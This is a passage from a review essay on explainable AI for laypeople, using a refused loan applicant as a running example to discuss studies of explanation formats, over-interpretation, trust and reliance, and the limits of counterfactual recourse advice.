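The social side of explanation is the hardest to put in a letter. The applicant may have another $12,000 at a different bank and not realise that the formula ignores it. A clerk would discover this within a minute of talking to her, but it wouldn't come up in a letter. The best option is to include the name of someone who has her file and will answer questions.

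Miller's findings mostly concern how people explain things to each other and do not prove that laypeople want the same from an automated system. Ahn and Alikhani tested this by comparing six styles of explanation in written scenarios that included a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation. One style gave all the causes, and another described what would have changed the outcome. The rest compared the person with her own past, with someone who got the opposite result, or (in two versions) with people who got the same result. People did not generally prefer the contrastive styles or find them easiest to understand. Preferences varied with the person, the situation and the mental effort involved. The experiment collected opinions, so it does not show which style led people to the right conclusions.

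### What people ask when they can ask anything

*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews in which 24 people with little or no knowledge of AI asked questions about one of two systems. Half considered an algorithm that Austria's public employment service had commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm, a logistic regression, used work history and personal details such as age, education and nationality. Job counsellors would have used its scores when deciding what support to offer, but the service put it on hold in 2021 after privacy objections, before it went live. The other half considered a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall.

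Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they could question a researcher for 15 minutes, then for another 15 minutes with a list of questions collected from AI developers and designers.

Many of their questions were about the system's introduction and use rather than the model's internals. Eighteen were about the purpose of introducing the system, 19 were about how the introduction would work, and 28 were about how the system would fit into the existing organisation, including who could see the data and whether anyone could correct a mistake. Eight people asked about privacy or the misuse of data. One job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis of them and asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" Only four questions were about who was responsible for the system.

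Participants asked more technical questions (187) than any other kind, but many came up only after they had received the list. Most of the 31 questions about which inputs the system used and why, however, came before the list, and 28 of the 31 concerned the employment algorithm. Laypeople therefore want some of what a feature attribution provides, at least when a system judges people.

These counts don't measure importance, because one talkative person can ask ten questions about a minor point. The participants were also deciding whether to adopt a system, and only six of their questions were about how it would handle a particular example. Someone the system had just refused would probably ask more about her own case.

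Schmude and colleagues use an alarm clock to show that the same "why?" can call for different kinds of answer. The clock buzzes because a circuit has closed, because its makers designed it to go off at the set time, and because its owner wants enough time before work. The bank's refusal can be explained in similar ways. The applicant scored 66 and needed 86, the formula is meant to pick out people who will repay, and somebody at the bank decided how much risk to accept. If she asks "Why 86?", she won't find the answer even in a full printout of the formula, because the number came from a business decision.

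For a later study, *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), the same research group prepared 36 questions and answers about the employment algorithm in advance and printed them on separate sheets. Nine covered the data, nine the details of the system, nine its use, and nine its context, such as its purpose and who was responsible for it. Of the 43 participants, 31 worked in eight groups and 12 worked alone. Everyone began with four basic sheets and could ask for others. They asked for the context sheets most often, and particularly valued information about the algorithm's political background and about job-seekers' inability to contest its decisions.

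Participants also valued the system details, especially the inputs and their weights. One sheet compared two invented job-seekers. The algorithm gave Martin, a cleaner with only compulsory schooling, a 52% chance of finding work, and Schifteh, who had a degree and worked in IT, a 30% chance. The group that read this sheet was surprised, and noticed that the algorithm lowered Schifteh's score for living in a particular district of the city. As Miller would expect, the comparison gave laypeople a specific difference to question, and they found a possible proxy without any statistical training.

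### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

An explanation can be accurate and still lead people to false conclusions. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of chronic disease predictions made by a logistic regression or a small decision tree. Both models are transparent, so the researchers could ensure that the explanations were completely faithful to the model.

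Each person saw four formats:

- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall
- a map of how one patient's prediction would change as two measurements varied
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as a tree or as an equation with its weights

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For instance, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important input. It did not show whether higher insulin would raise a patient's predicted risk, because the length of a bar shows how much an input matters but not in which direction.

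When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people answered correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it did not, the correct answer was always "cannot infer". People then did best with the counterfactual, at 39%, and significantly worse with the other three formats. Guessing at random among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time.

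On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times. This may be a habit from school tests, where questions usually have a definite answer. But an applicant probably also expects a letter from her bank to contain the answer.

A typical mistake with the counterfactual was to assume that the inputs it mentioned were the most important ones. The loan applicant could easily make this mistake too. After reading that $14,000 in her account would have been enough, she might conclude that her income hardly matters and not tell the bank about a raise.

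Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. Participants found the bar chart and the map easiest, and often read too much into them. But they found the model itself hard, and in the main analysis they were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the bar chart or the map. They did clearly better only with the counterfactual, and one format is weak evidence for a general rule. The study provides much stronger evidence that people over-interpret all four formats. It may even understate this problem, since people with less education did worse and 64% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

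A bank could state the limits of its explanation, as Xuan and colleagues recommend. The letter might add, "A higher income would also have helped. This letter does not tell you which factor counted most." The experiment did not test whether such warnings work.

### Why feeling that one understands is weak evidence

Xuan and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were. When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people who judged it correctly were more confident than people who got it wrong. When it didn't, the people who got it wrong were more confident. This difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself.

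People also show a related tendency to think they understand things far more deeply than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who uses a zip every day may be sure she knows how it works until a child asks her what holds the teeth together. Familiarity and a rough idea of how something works are enough to produce this feeling. Xuan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion with feature attributions. People who saw explanations of single decisions overestimated what they had learned and drew conclusions about how the model worked overall.

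In the interviews about the employment algorithm and the wristband, only four of the 24 participants said at the start that they did not understand the system well. One retired participant explained a high self-rating by mentioning television programmes about AI. After half an hour of questions and answers, four people rated their understanding higher than before and six rated it lower. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." The six had probably discovered how much there was to know and were judging themselves by a higher standard, rather than understanding less than before.

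The study with the printed sheets compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their results on a test. Participants had to work out whether a fictional job-seeker could correct his data, how the algorithm would classify him, what support he would get and whether he could appeal. People working alone solved about three of the four tasks on average, and people in groups about two, but the ratings did not reflect this difference. Across both settings, 12 people rated their understanding higher after reading the sheets, 11 rated it lower and 20 did not change their rating. A nurse whose rating fell from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale solved three tasks, while a manager whose rating rose from 2 to 4 solved two. The test was limited, since three of the tasks only required people to find a fact on the right sheet.

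Measuring satisfaction has the same weakness. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation, including SHAP, to a program that lets people train models without writing code. Ten novices and ten experts used and rated the explanations. The novices were more satisfied, while the experts complained more about missing detail. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.082), and the novices were using a tool rather than receiving decisions about themselves. If the difference is real, novices may need less detail, or they may be less able to notice when something is missing, and a satisfaction score cannot distinguish these possibilities.

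So a bank that asks customers whether their letters were clear will learn little about whether they understood them. It would learn more by asking a question with a checkable answer, such as whether an income of $70,000 would have led to approval. This is close to Räz's standard, under which someone who understands a model can say how its output would change. An applicant who has read only about the $14,000 should answer that she cannot tell.

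### Understanding the inputs

Many explanations refer to the model's inputs, so they are of little use to someone who does not know what those inputs mean. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. The applicant knows the word but cannot tell what the bank measured.

Rossberg and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood the inputs in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one for predicting from medical measurements whether someone smokes. The hardest input in the medical data was "hearing (left)", which people found harder to understand than blood tests with names like ALT and GTP. In the phone data, the hardest was "partner". The researchers suspect that people knew the words but not the scale of measurement. The ratings are rough,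 since only 54 of the 163 responses were usable and each input received about 13 or 14 ratings.

Rossberg and colleagues then looked for models that used clearer inputs. They took the ten inputs most useful for prediction and kept the five that people had rated easiest to understand. Compared with using the five most useful inputs, this changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points (averaged over the two possible outcomes). This suggests that choosing clearer inputs can have little effect on accuracy, at least when there are several good ones to choose from. But the explanations still contained awkward phrases, such as "not Month-to-month" to describe a customer's contract, and nobody has tested whether users understand these explanations better. The ratings also measure how well people *think* they understand an input, so the illusion of explanatory depth may affect them too.

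In the employment interviews, for example, one of the algorithm's inputs was called "regional labor market". A job counsellor asked what it meant, and the researcher answered that it sorted areas by how many jobs were available but also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor then called it "quite discriminatory". A chart that listed the input under its official name would have been faithful, but many readers would probably have passed over it.

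Even "account balance" needs a definition. It might mean the balance on the day of the application or the average over the past 90 days. If the applicant deposits $10,000 the day before she reapplies, the balance rises by $10,000 under the first definition and by about $111 under the second. The letter could prevent this confusion by defining the term in one more sentence. But if a heavily engineered input has no ordinary meaning, the bank has to either drop it and perhaps lose some accuracy, or keep it and send letters that leave out part of the real reason.

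### Can one explanation suit everyone?

Research so far gives little support for a single best explanation format for laypeople. Szymanski and colleagues, whose work Schmude and colleagues summarise, found that laypeople preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones. Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations helped people understand a university admissions model, but Bove and colleagues could not reproduce this benefit with car insurance. What people want to know also depends on how risky they think a system is. In the interviews, participants who thought a system was risky asked more about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how to operate it.

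One response is to give everyone a short explanation and let them ask for more. The printed sheets offered three levels of detail, and some participants liked being able to choose, while others found the material confusing or too much. The levels also caused confusion because the basic sheet showed only roughly how much each input counted, while a more detailed sheet gave the exact weights. One group with university degrees got stuck calculating Harald's chances because its members could not see why the rough weights and the exact calculation differed. None of the eight groups completed the calculation, although people working alone often did.

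The two groups made up mostly of job-seekers, the people an algorithm like this would be used to assess, gave up most often. Their members solved one or two tasks each, while everyone in a group of job trainers and their colleagues solved all four. One participant in the job-seekers' groups said, "I'm too stupid for that." Another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which every word is clear but the context is not. The job trainers knew and trusted one another, so the gap may have as much to do with how well the members of each group got along as with the explanations. Still, an explanation that works for the average layperson may not work for the people who most need it.

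Some participants preferred to rely on another person's judgement. One job-seeker's first question was whether the researcher would have voted for the system. Schmude and colleagues call this outsourcing. They warn that it can make people too dependent on whomever they ask, but they also see it as a normal way to share the work of understanding. They suggest that researchers cooperate with organisations that already advise people on money or legal matters. A chatbot might give some of this advice, though a novice would find its mistakes hard to spot. The bank could send the loan applicant a short letter about the $14,000 and attach the full calculation. She might never read the attachment, but a debt adviser could use it to tell her that a raise would help too.

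## Do explanations improve people's judgement or only their confidence?

A bank gives a refused loan applicant an explanation so that she will be better informed, and gives a loan officer one so that the officer will make better decisions. Either explanation might only make its reader more confident. To find out, researchers need to measure how well people judge separately from how confident they are in their judgement.

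### Ways to test an explanation

In the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of testing, the people who would use an explanation do their real task with it. A bank might give half its loan officers explanations alongside the model's scores and count the bad loans that each half approves. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such tests to include explanations written by people, because a method achieves little if its explanations help less than a colleague's.

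At the middle level, people do a simplified version of the task. For example, laypeople might judge invented loan applicants online, which costs less than taking loan officers away from their work. At the cheapest level, no people take part, and a developer measures a formal property of the model, such as its number of rules, as a stand-in for how well people would understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best when earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

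A recent shortcut is to replace the human participants with AI. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests whether explanations rank in the same order of helpfulness for language models as they did for people in an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues. On one of the two tasks, which used short biographies, the models did so well without advice that explanations could barely improve their results. This makes the models a poor guide to how explanations would affect people who do need help with that task.

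Tests with people also differ in what participants have to do. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and a new case, and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The bank's formula gives two points per $1,000 in the account, one per $1,000 of income and a quarter per year of age, so a 40-year-old with $6,000 in her account and an income of $60,000 scores 12 + 60 + 10 = 82. She needs 86, so the participant should predict that the bank refuses her. In counterfactual simulation, the participant has to say what change to the case would give a different output. Either $2,000 more in her account or $4,000 more income would be enough.

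Researchers can check the answers to both tasks, unlike ratings on a satisfaction scale. But the tasks test knowledge of the model, and someone could predict all of the bank's refusals without noticing that the bank turns away people who would have repaid.

### When more trust means worse decisions

Researchers test people's judgement by measuring appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines under-reliance as the share of the model's correct decisions that people overrule, and over-reliance as the share of its wrong decisions that they follow.

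Explanations can increase people's trust in a model while making their decisions worse. Suppose a loan officer gets a model's advice on 100 applications, and the advice is right for 70 and wrong for 30. The invented results below compare her decisions with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong advice she follows (of 30) | 12 | 24 |
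| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 69 |
| Her trust in the model (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.0 |

With explanations, she trusts the model more and follows its advice 87 times instead of 68, but she gets five more applicants wrong. She would do slightly better, getting 70 right, if she accepted all the advice without reading it.

In general, if the model is right in a share *m* of cases, and the officer follows a share *r* of its right advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice, then her accuracy on yes-or-no decisions is

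*mr* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *w*).

If an explanation raises both *r* and *w* by 0.1, her accuracy changes by 0.1 × (2*m* − 1), which is a gain of four percentage points when *m* is 0.7. She is no better at telling right advice from wrong, but her accuracy rises because she follows more advice and most of it is right. So even a rise in accuracy does not show that an explanation improved anyone's judgement, unless the researchers report results for right and wrong advice separately.

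Researchers can ask people about trust in the same experiment that tests their judgement without much risk of affecting the result. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people who had to rate their trust in an AI assistant made 61.9% of their final decisions correctly, compared with 60.2% for people who did not.

### Trust in an unfavourable court ruling

Someone who loses a court case has to decide whether to accept the ruling, not whether to follow advice. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

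Cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, which is more emotional, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among people who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, people were about neutral on trust and still leaned towards appealing.

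The researchers regard this as encouraging for courts. They argue that explanations raise trust by making the process seem fair, and they attribute 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust to people feeling respected. This fits earlier work by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* reports two experiments in which people considered an AI judge less fair than a human one, though the gap narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing or gave more interpretable decisions. A person who feels that the court has treated her properly may reasonably decide to avoid the cost of an appeal.

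But the figures would look the same if the explanations had discouraged people with good cases from appealing. Suppose that 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and that 60% of each group would appeal if they got no explanation. That makes 12 appeals from people who should have won and 48 from people who should not. If an explanation reduces the total from 60 to 45, all 15 missing appeals might be from people who should have lost, or six of them might be from people who should have won.

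An experiment could test whether explanations improve judgement by making the ruling correct for some participants and clearly wrong for others, then comparing how much the explanation discouraged each group from appealing. The press release reports no such comparison. The participants also had nothing at stake, and there is little evidence from people who do. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers have evaluated AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases involved AI in a UK justice setting.

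### Explanations with no content

If explanations raise trust mainly by showing respect, they might do so even when they contain no information. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a bare request, and 94% agreed if the person mentioned being in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the person only added "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

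Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a prototype that gave nutrition advice. Each of the 30 participants saw real explanations, explanations with no information in them, or no explanations. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference, so it is better evidence that empty explanations can raise trust than that they raise it as much as real ones do.

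In the less famous second half of the photocopier experiment, the person had twenty pages to copy, and the empty reason no longer helped, though a real one did. People may therefore consider reasons more critically when they have more to lose, as a refused borrower does. "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria" probably satisfies few people who badly need the money. Still, it would be useful to include an empty explanation in a study like the one about courts, to show how much of the extra trust depended on the explanation's content.

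True but irrelevant information can have a similar effect. In the bar exam experiment by Correll, Havens and Nourani, charts of this kind made people more willing to agree with a discriminatory model.

### Experiments on decisions

People can understand a model better without making better judgements with its help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and some people could see its weights while others saw only its estimates. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its estimate for a new flat, but they were not significantly better at following the model when doing so would have helped them.

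The experiments also included unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's estimate was badly wrong. People who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload, since people studying the weights may have paid less attention to the flat.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each might catch the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not improve results beyond showing the AI's confidence, but they made people more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

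Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of advice from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Each student answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. The explanation was either a few sentences from a language model or a map of the parts of the image that mattered most.

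| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence slightly without improving their accuracy, though 27 people are too few to rule out a modest effect on accuracy. A second experiment with 100 students had a similar result. Students without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and every kind of AI help at least doubled that, but neither kind of explanation did significantly better than the answer alone.

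The result was quite different when 80 students answered LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues chose ten hard questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly, and gave each of four groups of students a different kind of help.

| What the students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
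| With the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations followed more of the good advice and recovered from more of the bad. Compliance alone cannot explain this, because a student who accepted every answer would have scored 60%. The explanations also helped much more than the experts' explanations from Bansal's experiment, which provide the human baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for. This is among the clearest cases of improved judgement in the literature. However, each group had only 20 students, all from technical subjects, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

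Cohen and colleagues think the difference between the two tasks may be partly due to the form of the explanation. An LSAT question is a short argument in words, so a student can compare it with a written explanation line by line and see where the reasoning goes wrong. With a visual puzzle, she first has to translate the words into shapes. But the experiments also used different AI models, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

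A loan decision seems closer to the visual puzzle in this respect. An officer who reads that a low balance took 30 points off the score can check that the balance is low, but not whether 30 points is the right amount. That depends on how thousands of other borrowers behaved, which the explanation doesn't show her.

Explanations in familiar terms do not necessarily improve people's judgement. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested models that first identify features with ordinary names and then base their answer on those features. In one study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions using models whose features included "plaque" and "scale". In the other, 104 people, none of them professional players, played blackjack with models whose features included the total of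 the player's cards. People's choices moved closer to the models', but their accuracy did not rise significantly, and they sometimes trusted a model when they should not have.

### What the experiments add up to

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference.

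An AI's advice can still improve people's decisions when the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone. If an officer alone is right 70% of the time, the model alone 85% and the two together 80%, the officer has gained ten percentage points but remains five below the model. An explanation that helped her spot the model's mistakes should close that gap, but on average explanations did not.

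*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) is a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants. People who had both AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help, but the explanations added only a little to the benefit of the advice. Haag's earlier meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), also concluded that explanations were not the main reason for the improvement. In the 2026 analysis, studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller than the reported average.

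The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies, although single experiments sometimes favour one type. Chen and colleagues, for instance, found that examples of similar cases were the only explanations that improved people's performance. But a bank could not safely conclude from this that examples would help its own officers.

A small average effect could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help with some tasks and hinder others. The LSAT and New York flat experiments suggest the latter. If so, a bank would learn more from a trial with its own officers and model than from the average.

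### How rarely anyone tests a method on people

Most researchers who propose explanation methods don't test them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases suggesting a human evaluation. Suh and colleagues read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested their method on people.

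The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for phrases such as "human experiment" and "user feedback", but its published list of terms leaves out "user study", probably the most common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues respond to doubts about the search by arguing that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Counts from leading AI conferences are higher than that. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review papers and found user studies in 11% of them, and an earlier survey of 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues found them in one in five. By any of these counts, a large majority of methods reach the public without being tested on people.

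Some of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many tests measured little more than whether people found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Among the papers that mentioned people but tested nobody, some treated a test as unnecessary because the method was explainable by design. The experiment with New York flats gives good reason to doubt that argument, because people could easily miss the mistakes of the most readable model even though it was simple to simulate.

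### Getting people to check

People may have sensible reasons for accepting advice without checking it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In its maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking much easier. When checking with the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze, people tended not to check. This would also explain why written reasons helped with the LSAT but not with the visual puzzles.

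Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some people decide for themselves before seeing the answer, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. *First Impressions* (2026) describes a similar result from Li and colleagues, who combined explanations with guided reflection in a diabetes prediction task. People relied less on bad advice and made more accurate decisions.

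Slowing people down doesn't always improve their judgement. *From Text to Trust* reports an experiment in which a language model wrote analyses to help people decide. Some people saw the analyses all at once, and others saw them one at a time so that they could think about each. Neither arrangement significantly changed their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. The analyses shown one at a time came in random order, which may have kept people from concentrating on the most important ones.

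People also don't always use the tools they have. Furby and colleagues gave some participants sliders they could move to correct a feature the model had got wrong or to see how its answer would change. It took several such attempts to understand how the model decided, but only 23 of the 52 blackjack players with sliders moved one, and five of the 12 dermatology experts did not touch theirs.

A system can also take over some of the decisions about when to check an AI's answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated the score on the visual puzzles if the AI's answer had been used whenever the AI gave one option a much higher probability than the next, and the student's own answer had been used otherwise. The score would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that students achieved when they saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. Cohen and colleagues calculated this afterwards from the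 same students' answers, so the rule still needs its own trial. It also doesn't prevent errors when the AI is confident and wrong.

The information about herself is probably the easiest thing for the refused applicant to check. Before giving the reason for the refusal, the bank could list in its letter the balance and income it used, and ask her to compare them with her own records. She could do that in a few minutes, and a mistake might give her grounds to challenge the decision. She might dislike the extra work, though. In Buçinca's experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, so a bank that chose its letters by customer satisfaction might well discard those that made applicants think about the decision.

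## When does advice on what to change actually work?

According to the bank's letter, the refused applicant would have got her loan with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. If the bank's figures about her were right, the obvious next step is to save another $10,000. She wants recourse, the ability to get a better decision in future by changing something about her situation. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) reports that organisations that give counterfactuals like this one cite their clarity and compliance with European data protection law. But the letter describes a past application, so it can be true even if she saves the money and her next application fails.

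### Finding the nearest approval

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the standard way to compute a counterfactual. It defines a counterfactual as a change to some of a person's inputs, ideally as small as possible, while everything else stays the same.

When developers train a model, they hold the past cases fixed and search for the best parameters. To find a counterfactual, they hold the model *f* fixed and search for an altered applicant *x′* that minimises

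*λ* × (*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*.

Here *y′* is the score the applicant needs, and *d* measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one, *x*. The computer raises *λ* until *f(x′)* is close enough to *y′*. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input usually varies:

*d(x, x′)* = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ.

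MAD is the median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half of all applicants fall.

Under the bank's points formula, the applicant is 20 points short of the 86 she needs. Suppose the MAD is $5,000 for balances, $8,000 for incomes and ten years for ages. She could make up the 20 points with $10,000 more in her account (a distance of 2), $20,000 more income (2.5) or 80 more years of age (8). Splitting the points equally between balance and income gives a distance of 2.25. The nearest approval is therefore the one in the letter, which requires $10,000 more in her account.

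This way of measuring distance tends to produce advice to change only one or two inputs, which is easier to communicate. If the bank squared the terms before adding them, the nearest approved profile would have about $5,900 more in the account, $7,500 more income and three more years of age.

The advice also depends on how much other applicants vary. If the MAD for incomes were $15,000, an extra $20,000 of income would be at a distance of only 1.33, and the letter would recommend a raise instead of savings, even though neither the applicant nor the bank's formula had changed. The nearest change therefore may not be the easiest one for her to make. Wachter and colleagues call their distance a first choice that developers should refine for each task. They also recommend offering several different counterfactuals, because a single one may concern something the person cannot change.

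Some counterfactuals are useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race. These counterfactuals are evidence that the network's treatment of those students depended on race, but no student can act on them. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

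Later methods restrict the search to changes that people can make, but what is possible varies from person to person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a user study in which one participant ruled out any credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. The paper suggests asking people for such limits and building them into the search. If the loan applicant had the same 20% limit, the bank could tell her that an income of $60,000 and a balance of $9,000 would be enough.

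According to the studies summarised in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important inputs, especially after a refusal. But a counterfactual that does not fit a person's needs may be worse than such a list, so it may be worth asking people what they need.

### What the applicant takes for granted

Günther and colleagues imagine that the applicant plans to reapply in two years, expecting to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year. By then she will have the $14,000, but she will also earn more and be 34 instead of 32. The letter covered only the change in her balance, so she is making assumptions about the rest. Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions and write them mathematically, using *t* for the bank's threshold, *x*₀ for the applicant when the bank refused her, and *x*꜀ for the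 counterfactual.

- Monotonicity means that going further than the advice does no harm. If she increases input *j* by any extra amount *λ*, the bank still approves her: *f*(*x*꜀ + *λe*ⱼ) ≥ *t*, where *e*ⱼ means a change in that input alone.
- Stability of the counterfactual means that moderate changes in her other circumstances do not matter. Each input has a lower and an upper limit around its value in *x*꜀, and the bank approves everyone within those limits: *f(x)* ≥ *t*.
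- Stability around the input means that the same advice works for people like her. There are limits around *x*₀ such that the bank refuses everyone within them but would approve them after the same change: *f(x)* < *t* ≤ *f*(*x* + (*x*꜀ − *x*₀)).

The bank's formula is monotonic because more of any input only adds points, and the applicant's plan works. At 34 she would score 28 + 55 + 8.5 = 91.5. But the advice is not strictly stable in either sense. A balance of $14,000 gives her exactly 86 points, so the bank would refuse her if her income fell by a single dollar. A 31-year-old with the same income and balance who followed the same advice would score 85.75 and be refused. Both problems arise from recommending the nearest approval, which tends to lie right at the threshold. If the bank recommended $16,000 instead, she could lose up to $4,000 of income and still get the loan.

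More complex models can violate these assumptions in ways that a safety margin does not fix. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest on American census data to predict who has a high income. In their example, a person could get a favourable prediction by working longer hours, then lose it by working longer still. A lender's model could have similar quirks:

| What the applicant assumes | How a complex model could prove her wrong |
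|---|---|
| Saving more than $14,000 also works | The few past borrowers with over $20,000 happened to default, so the model refuses people above that balance |
| Being two years older changes nothing | The model requires a higher balance from people over 33 |
| Similar people get the same advice | For people who earn over $51,000, the model looks at something other than the balance |

A bank may be unlikely to use such an odd model, but the applicant cannot tell from the letter whether it does. Günther and colleagues prove that if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual without either kind of stability gives no information about the model's decisions for other people. They found the same problem with SHAP for very deep trees. Monotonicity in one input is not enough, because it guarantees approval only for people who match the counterfactual exactly in every other input.

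The applicant might prefer advice that works whatever else about her changes. The bank's formula allows this, since $43,000 in her account would give her 86 points even with no income. But Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that for some models and people no such advice exists, so no method can always find it. Nearly all existing methods guarantee only that the change works if everything else stays the same.

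The bank may also replace its model before she reapplies. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that a counterfactual for one model may fail for another equally good model, and that recourse can fail when the data change. If the bank retrains its model every year, the applicant's two-year plan has to satisfy a model that doesn't exist yet. She would be safer if the bank made a business decision to honour its advice for a fixed period.

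### When one change causes another

The applicant expects her higher income to increase her savings, but the method that produced the letter treats income and savings as unrelated. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that a counterfactual produced this way can be poor advice even if it is a good explanation.

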